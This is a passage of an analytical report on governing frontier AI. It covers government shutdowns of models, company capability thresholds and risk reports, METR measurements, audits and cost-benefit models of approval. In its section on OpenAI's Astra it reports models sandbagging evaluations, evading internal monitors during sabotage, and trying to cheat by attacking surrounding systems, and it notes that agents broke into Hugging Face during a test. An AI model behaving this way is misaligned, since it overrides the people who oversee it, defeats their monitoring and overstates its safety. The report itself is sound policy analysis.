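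The closest thing to a public standard is a draft scale for scoring jailbreaks, which Anthropic is writing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, because the technique was simple. The scale is a sensible start, but the companies writing it will have their own products assessed with it, and the government hasn't said it will use the scale.

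The Commerce Department could publish a standard itself. Mayer Brown notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security has a temporary category for newly controlled items, which it could use to specify the technical features that make a model a concern. All developers would then face the same threshold, and the department could still license exceptions case by case.

The government was quick once it had acted. It cleared Fable 5 in 18 days, while the goal for a high-risk medical device is 180 days and many truck drivers wait six months or more. The government sent its letter without the review by other departments that a licence application gets, and Kessler told the House committee that the law didn't require that review. But although officials had known about the launch in advance, the shutdown came three days after it, when the product already had a huge number of users. Anthropic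 had a few hours to respond, and its customers had no warning.

**Consistency between firms.** The government gave Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI only a request, but the delays were of similar length. Part of the difference in treatment arose because OpenAI had not launched yet and could agree to wait. The rest is harder to judge. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and Just Security notes that some people therefore suspected the government of targeting the company. A White House official said the two matters were completely unrelated.

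Even the administration's defenders described the problem as partly personal. One source familiar with its thinking told Axios that a solution might come down to a better attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". But a developer's better attitude would not make its model safer. Without published criteria, even an official who treated both companies fairly could not prove it.

To appeal, Anthropic could negotiate with the department that had imposed the controls. The executive order creates no right to challenge a decision made under it, and the 26 June letter let Lutnick tighten the restrictions again if circumstances changed.

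Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) summarises the complaint, which argued among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control law. Legion dropped the case after the controls ended, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. Legion's lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

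The suit therefore did not settle that question. This could easily happen again, because a restriction that lasts two or three weeks will usually end before a judge can rule on it. The government could then keep using a power that no court has examined.

### Secret licensing, or speed in an emergency

Conner makes the full case against this system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when the public can have it, and that every developer has seen what happens to a company that resists.

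Officials have come close to confirming that the review is hardly voluntary. Lutnick said that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

Conner argues that secrecy makes abuse easier because the public would not find out about it. He imagines an administration that gives its own party's campaign staff early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other party, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

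Some conservatives and libertarians also object. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman and a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to conduct the reviews in public.

There is also a serious argument for acting quickly. Models improve within months, and ordinary rule-making often takes longer. If a jailbreak really had opened up the world's strongest hacking model, criminals could have started using it that night, and nobody could have undone the break-ins. A pause of two or three weeks is very disruptive for users but does little permanent harm. An official who waits for proof in such a case puts other people's computers at risk. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass defended the department by saying it had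 dealt with its security concerns in just two weeks, Semafor reported.

Kessler went further and told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Flexible powers let officials respond to dangers that a written rule would miss, and California's DMV used one to close freeways to Waymo. But the DMV acted under published regulations and gave its reasons publicly.

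The emergency argument supports what the government did on 12 June, if its evidence was as good as it thought, but not keeping the framework secret in October. After four months, officials could have published the procedure, the conditions and the route of appeal while keeping the hacking tests classified. The FDA similarly tells companies what an application must contain while protecting their trade secrets.

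Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic's position is similar. On the day of the shutdown, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

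## Companies' capability thresholds and proposals for binding limits

The US government keeps its threshold for dangerous hacking ability secret, but the leading AI developers publish their thresholds. Their safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the developers promise to test for these abilities and to strengthen the safeguards on any model that has one. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It reported that 12 companies had published one and that eight of them had set conditions for halting development.

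| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Four: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement | "Tracked" and "critical" capability levels in several fields |
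| Who judges the safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An internal governance body |

The companies disagree about which abilities need a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for cyberattacks, although hacking was the reason for the June dispute over Fable 5. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its ordinary usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

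OpenAI's High level covers models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and its Critical level covers models that could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Google DeepMind added lower, tracked levels in April 2026. A model that reaches one gets a proportionate assessment before it becomes critically dangerous, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. ConductAtlas, a service that follows changes in companies' terms, reports that an internal body must approve a safety case before Google DeepMind deploys a model broadly.

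### From definition to release: OpenAI's Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

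OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that after a few days of tests the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. OpenAI began treating Astra as if it had. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored the model whenever it acted as an agent, and promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

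OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on it than the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

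The company then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In attempts to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers check for requests that the model fails to refuse, and OpenAI initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked, giving it very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding computers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its safeguards, and Astra never did.

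OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first alarm. The threshold was a general rule, since any model meeting either condition needs the stronger safeguards. But OpenAI, which would earn money from the release, approved Astra's safeguards as an individual case. OpenAI gave no pass mark for the refusal test, so outsiders can't tell whether 85% would also have been enough.

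OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told the model Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. A different judge might have hesitated to release Astra, but OpenAI did so partly because the model broke fewer security rules than its predecessor when nobody had told it to misbehave.

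The threshold does seem to have slowed OpenAI's development and increased its computing needs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But OpenAI would probably have taken some of these measures without a threshold, because in July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test.

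### From fixed commitments to risk reports

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, and a model that reached a higher level had to have the controls listed for that level.

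Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It had also found lists of controls for future models too rigid. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers don't.

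Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The report must describe the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. If the case depends heavily on the argument that rivals create similar risks anyway, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

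Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has a model past its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. It has promised no delay in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and some are careless.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defends numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also covers an unreleased "Model 2". Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this model scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to replace Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

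OpenAI loosened its rules in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. Part of this was a change of labels, because the old score took safeguards into account and the new levels describe only the model's ability. The exception for rivals does weaken the rules, since it lets a company cite the least careful developer as a reason to lower its standards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework, but it judged Astra under that framework.

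In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI cautiously accepts Anthropic's change because it considers honesty about constraints better than retaining promises that nobody will keep. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic discloses about itself. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, arguing that the company broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

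Anthropic's old promises were never as fixed as they looked, because the company could always rewrite them. It updated the new policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those updates reworded a threshold. Some of the rewording was sensible. But a developer can redefine a threshold after a bad test result if its board agrees, whereas a truck driver who fails an eye test can't redefine 20/40 vision. State laws that hold companies to their published frameworks limit this only if the frameworks contain definite promises. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic both now keep separate documents for their legal duties, so a change in the main policy doesn't necessarily change what a regulator can enforce.

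### Why it is hard to show that a capability is absent

A model that breaks into a protected test system once has shown that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly. Even when the testers do everything right, repeated failures don't rule out a low success rate. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a 1% success rate, a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would succeed ten times on average.

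That calculation assumes that criminals use the same methods as the testers, but they may find better ones. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the effect was small. Its first policy required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. Anthropic later removed the fixed margin because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be.

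Models can also become too capable for the tests to measure well. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR could only estimate a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In November 2026 METR published results on longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

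A regulator could not safely use a number like this as a fixed limit. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours might really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. At METR's rate of doubling, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so a regulator could be that early or late in deciding that models had crossed a limit.

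The answer also depends on which tasks the testers choose. Models do best where a computer can check the result, as in coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A coding test might therefore lead testers to conclude that a model can replace a research team even if it still chooses poor projects.

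By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than the company liked. In its risk report that month, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and because there had been no public reports of such automation since the model's release, which was evidence that Anthropic could not have had before releasing it.

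OpenAI's response to Astra avoids part of this problem. The company acted once it could no longer rule out the ability, without waiting for proof, and a false alarm would have led only to some delay and extra security. But as models improve, developers will be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in more and more of them. The threshold will then no longer distinguish between models, and decisions will depend entirely on the judgement about safeguards.

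### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

The threshold for automated research matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring on all the other dangers quickly. Under Anthropic's policy, models cross this threshold if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

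Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by nine each year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research software would have to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or fourfold to ninefold. Cotra's final guess is about tenfold, because each new discovery is harder than the last.

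After months examining Anthropic's internal data, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The central estimate was therefore right at the threshold, and the range extended well to either side.

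Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

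Acting on an expectation is reasonable here, because a company that waited to observe runaway progress might have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast made from private data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

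Crossing the threshold does not stop Anthropic from training or releasing models. The company's plan includes ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work, systematic alignment tests and outside review of its Risk Reports. The policy requires outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the threshold. Since Anthropic based its finding on future models, it is unclear whether any existing model is past the threshold. The next report is due by about February 2027.

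### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a model can cross a capability threshold without being likely to cause enough harm to cross a risk threshold.

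In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage. Suppose the limit is one point. A model that is very good at hacking but available only to vetted security firms might add 0.2 points, while a weaker model with open weights might add two. The risk threshold would restrict the weaker model because it exceeds the limit, whereas a capability threshold would restrict the stronger one.

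Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about, but nobody can yet reliably estimate the probabilities they depend on. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

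Companies have since moved towards judging risk directly. Google DeepMind explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Anthropic's standard for the whole industry, developers should make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a risk threshold without a number. Koessler and colleagues had expected risk thresholds to become more important once estimates improved, but the companies made this move before estimates had improved. Judging risk directly lets companies take good safeguards into account, but two honest people can read the same report and disagree about whether the model passes.

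### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested perplexity as a measure, an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

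Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. The tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, and converts the result back into a number of choices. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain, on average, as somebody picking among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. The test is automatic, takes little compute, and works at every stage of training. It also has no obvious ceiling like those METR keeps reaching, since a slightly better model should get a slightly better score.

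Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is strong. Text prediction mainly reflects pre-training, while later training teaches a model to solve problems and use tools, which is how DeepSeek turned V3 into R1. A developer could also fine-tune a model to predict the test passages badly while still doing everything else well. Human ability is also an awkward reference point for this measure, because language models became better than people at predicting the next word years before they could do most human jobs.

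Kaplan's third objection may be the most serious for safety. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning, and perplexity would barely reflect the gains. OpenAI warned in August that models can learn to collect rewards in training without doing what their developers intended, and the training it paused was reinforcement learning. Perplexity could still be useful as one of several triggers for closer testing, but as the sole limit it would share the main weakness of compute thresholds.

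### A legal power to block training

Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but wants Congress to regulate leading developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would require them to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

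His waiting period would cover models that a company uses only internally, the case that Anthropic's acceleration threshold addresses. The wait would also be a substantial delay, since the time horizons that METR measures double in about 110 days, and 60 to 90 days is more than half of that. Yet it might be too short for a thorough review, since METR's study of Anthropic took months with the company's cooperation.

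David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic could benefit because it can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and because a rule that slows every developer protects those already ahead. But a wait triggered by a much stronger model would bind the leaders first, and a power to block training could be used against Anthropic, which had two products shut down in June. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting developers well behind the leaders and giving the decisions to officials with no stake in any developer.

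Sacks's charge applies at least as well to the OpenAI proposal, because the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law unless the government permits it. A voluntary agreement also has the weakness that Anthropic cited when it gave up its fixed commitments, because companies that don't join aren't bound by the limits.

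### Independent audits before release

In *Safe before sale* (2023), Stein and Dunlop, whose case for an FDA for AI is discussed above, proposed that developers should have to prove to a regulator that their models are safe, and that independent auditors should help check the evidence. Mandatory industry fees would pay for this work, so the examiners would not depend on winning business from the companies they examine.

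Current outside reviews are less independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. Anthropic also chooses its reviewers, though its trust must approve them, and its policy asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report. These reports do not come out with each new model, so Anthropic can release a model before any outsider has commented on it. Illinois will require yearly audits, but these need not come before a release either.

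An auditor can check whether a developer tried hard enough to detect a dangerous ability, as METR did when it noticed the missing survey answer, but neither of them can prove that the ability is absent. An audit at release would still come too late for dangers that arise in training or internal use. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which criticised early compute thresholds, recommends that auditors examine the whole company, including the models it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor with that access could have watched OpenAI decide that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and published a second opinion before 3 September.

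## Errors and administrative costs compared

Thresholds, government reviews and outside audits all cost money and lead to mistakes. Lawyers and economists have compared these costs since the 1970s, mostly for older subjects such as pilots' licences and bank charters. Their work helps explain when a categorical threshold is cheaper than case-by-case conditional approval, and simple arithmetic shows how much the comparison depends on the size of the possible harm.

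### The economics of rules and standards

Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, treated precision in law as having costs and benefits, so that a government should keep adding rules as long as each new one does more good than it costs. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), adapted their list of costs for government agencies. An agency has to consider how readily people will obey a rule, how often it will be applied to the wrong cases or miss cases it should cover, and what it costs to write and apply.

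Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. A rule could ban everybody over 60 from flying airliners, ban anybody who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident, or set out tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The age limit is easy to apply but grounds healthy pilots. The ban on unreasonable risk matches what the public wants, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be slow and difficult to use.

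In 1959 the US aviation regulator set the age limit for airline pilots at 60, while admitting that its data did not point to any particular age. It then refused every request for an exemption, without a hearing. By the early 1980s between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year, and training a replacement cost about $250,000, so replacing them all would have cost $125 million to $250 million a year. A panel set up at Congress's request found no medical or simulator test that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace the age limit.

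Diver narrowly favoured keeping the limit. Individual screening would have saved some careers but also let through pilots with undetectable problems, and he thought even a modest saving on hearings was enough to make the limit the better choice. A weakness of his argument, which the trucking cases make plain, is that a regulator that refuses every exemption never finds out how the people it refused would have performed. Congress raised the limit to 65 in 2007, but it is still a fixed age.

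Kaplow added that a rule usually costs more to create than a standard, because officials must investigate the problem and settle the details in advance, but a standard costs more to use, because somebody must work out those details in every case. Rules therefore save money when there are many similar cases. Suppose a careful rule costs 200 to write and 1 to apply, while an individual decision costs 5. The rule saves 4 per case, so it breaks even after 50. If 15 models a year need a decision and the technology makes the rule obsolete after two years, the agency will have used it only 30 times and lost money.

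Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule can be detailed, like the pilot tables, and a standard can be applied crudely. Regulators might therefore be able to answer the objection that thresholds are too blunt for AI by setting separate limits for hacking and biology, without reviewing each case individually.

Diver expected agencies to use vaguer criteria for licences than for prohibitions, because a licensing official has to predict how somebody will behave, which is hard to reduce to a formula, and because there are usually fewer cases. He made an exception for licences that involve many small decisions, such as driving licences, because clear rules save the most money there. Trucking regulators eventually replaced their exemptions for insulin and eyesight with general rules. The most advanced AI models are closer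 to Diver's example of a new bank, with few applicants, large stakes and conditions that vary by case.

Diver's figures on banks also suggest that case-by-case approval can be inconsistent. The US Comptroller of the Currency received about 120 formal applications a year for new national banks in the 1970s and judged them on loosely defined factors such as management and community need. The office approved 18% of applications in 1967, 66% in 1973, 45% in 1977 and 88% in 1980. Some of that variation reflected economic conditions and open changes of policy, but a Senate committee found that internal reviewers often disagreed and that vague standards had exposed the office to charges of favouritism. Diver still thought the vagueness was reasonable. The risk that a new bank would fail or weaken its competitors depended on many factors that varied by market, so a precise rule would probably have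 led to serious mistakes.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A government can also act after a product is on sale, by ordering the company to withdraw it or pay for the damage. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how these tools fit together. A company tests a product and becomes more or less confident that it is good. The company gives up if its confidence falls too low and releases the product if it rises high enough. Everyone keeps learning after release, and the product comes off the market if the new evidence is bad enough. Without regulation, the company in this model would release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether the product helps people or harms them.

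The best mix of approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability depends on how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. If it benefits them little, companies test too many doubtful products, because they profit from the successes without bearing the losses from failures. The regulator should then set the approval and withdrawal standards that would be best for society, and use liability to discourage companies from testing poor candidates. If a good product greatly benefits others, as a vaccine does, companies have too little reason to develop it. The regulator should then drop liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal.

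Henry and colleagues compare this result with real industries. Makers of ordinary consumer goods face little review before sale but can be sued. Drug companies must run clinical trials and are rarely liable, and a drug takes about 12 years from early laboratory tests to approval. Aviation is in between, with fairly lenient certification and a serious threat of lawsuits. The Boeing 737 MAX was certified after less than two years of tests. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, so the threat of liability was not enough to make up for weak certification.

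Liability is likely to work even less well for the worst AI risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so a developer facing a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has little more reason to be careful than one facing a small chance of bankruptcy. Insurance does not cover the rest either. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI-related claims from companies' policies. The case for leniency in Henry and colleagues' model also assumes that withdrawing a product stops the harm, which is true of a hosted AI system but not of one with open weights.

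### A worked example

To compare errors and administrative costs, suppose 100 AI models have crossed a capability threshold, and the government can either ban them all or review each one.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of models | 100 |
| p | Share of models that are dangerous | 0.1 |
| H | Harm from one false approval | 1,000 |
| B | Benefit lost through one false refusal | 50 |
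| c | Cost of reviewing one model | 5 |
| f | Share of safe models that reviewers refuse | 0.2 |
| s | Share of dangerous models that reviewers catch | Varies |
| m | Share of the harm that remains after monitoring | Varies |

If one unit is a million dollars, a dangerous model causes a billion dollars in damage and a review costs five million. Nobody knows the real values, but the comparison depends only on their ratios.

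Ten of the models are dangerous and 90 are safe. A ban stops all ten but deprives the public of the 90 safe ones, losing N(1 − p)B = 90 × 50 = 4,500 in benefits. Releasing all the models without review or monitoring would cause 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 in harm, so the ban is better.

The cost of review has three parts:

N × [p(1 − s)mH + (1 − p)fB + c]

Reviewers wrongly refuse 20% of the 90 safe models. These 18 false refusals cost 50 each, or 900 in total, and reviewing all 100 models costs another 500. Review therefore costs 1,400 even if no dangerous model gets through.

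The remaining part of review's total is the harm from the dangerous models that reviewers miss. If monitoring achieves nothing, m is 1 and each miss adds the full 1,000. The ban's total is 3,100 more than the 1,400 already counted for review, so review has the lower total as long as reviewers miss fewer than 3.1 of the ten dangerous models on average, which means catching more than 69% of them. A team that caught 80% would miss two, bringing review's total to 3,400.

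Monitoring after approval makes review easier to justify. If officials notice trouble early enough to prevent half of the harm, m is 0.5 and each miss does 500 units of harm. Reviewers can then miss 6.2 of the ten dangerous models and still do better than the ban, so they need to catch only 38%. Larger harms make review harder to justify. If each dangerous model would do 10,000 units of harm and monitoring prevents none of it, reviewers can miss only 0.31 of the ten and must catch about 97%.

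| Harm from one false approval | Share left after monitoring | Share of dangerous models reviewers must catch | Known dangerous models a test must catch in a row to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 38% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 97% | 96 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 94% | 47 |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. A test that caught only 69% of dangerous models would have about a 4% chance of catching nine in a row (0.69⁹ ≈ 0.04), so nine straight successes are fairly good evidence that a test does better than that. Proving a 97% catch rate would take 96 confirmed dangerous models, and nobody has that many. Researchers could train harmless test models to hide an ability and see whether evaluators find it, but real dangers may be hidden in other ways. When the possible harm is very large, a regulator might be unable to prove that even an excellent test is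 good enough.

Stricter reviewers catch more dangerous models but also refuse more safe ones. In the example, a dangerous model does 1,000 in harm and refusing a safe one loses 50, so catching one more dangerous model justifies up to 20 more false refusals. If the harm is 10,000, it justifies up to 200, which is more than the number of safe models. A review that can't reliably tell the two groups apart will then either approve too many dangerous models or become in effect a ban that loses the benefits of the safe ones.

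The formula also omits the cost of monitoring. If a team catches 80% of dangerous models, monitoring that halves the harm from those it misses saves 1,000 units. The government would have to monitor all 74 approved models, 72 safe and two dangerous, so it could spend up to 13.5 units on each before monitoring cost more than it saved. That is almost three times what it spent on the review. A regulator with a tight budget might therefore get more from reading incident reports than from a longer examination before release, provided that it can still act on what it learns.

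### When a release cannot be undone

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, officials can still learn about the harm but can do little to stop it, so m stays near 1. In this example, reviewers must therefore catch 69% of dangerous open models, whereas 38% would be enough for hosted models with good monitoring. Reviewers can thus be right to approve a model as a hosted service but refuse the release of its weights.

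*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies a similar problem in competition law. Officials learn whether a merger is harmful only after it has happened, when breaking up the company is expensive. The paper works out when officials should promise never to reopen the case. Such a promise can make sense because companies will not invest in combining their factories if they expect to be split up again. Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as that promise, except that the developer makes the decision and the public bears the risk.

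Guerreiro and colleagues propose approving AI in two stages. The regulator decides whether a system can be released to the public immediately or must first be tested on a limited group of users. After the test, the regulator either allows a wider release or has the system withdrawn. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this to taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, because developers may be more optimistic about the risks than everyone else and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. An optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases too soon, whereas a compulsory test works regardless of what the developer believes.

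How much a company can learn from a small test depends on the danger. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance of learning about the risk is (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of test users, κ is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and α describes how quickly information arrives. If κ is one million and the company tests on 10,000 users, the chance is 63% when α is 0.1 but only 10% when α is 0.5. Fraud is probably closer to the first case, and help with a biological weapon is probably closer to the second, since perhaps one user in many millions would ask for it.

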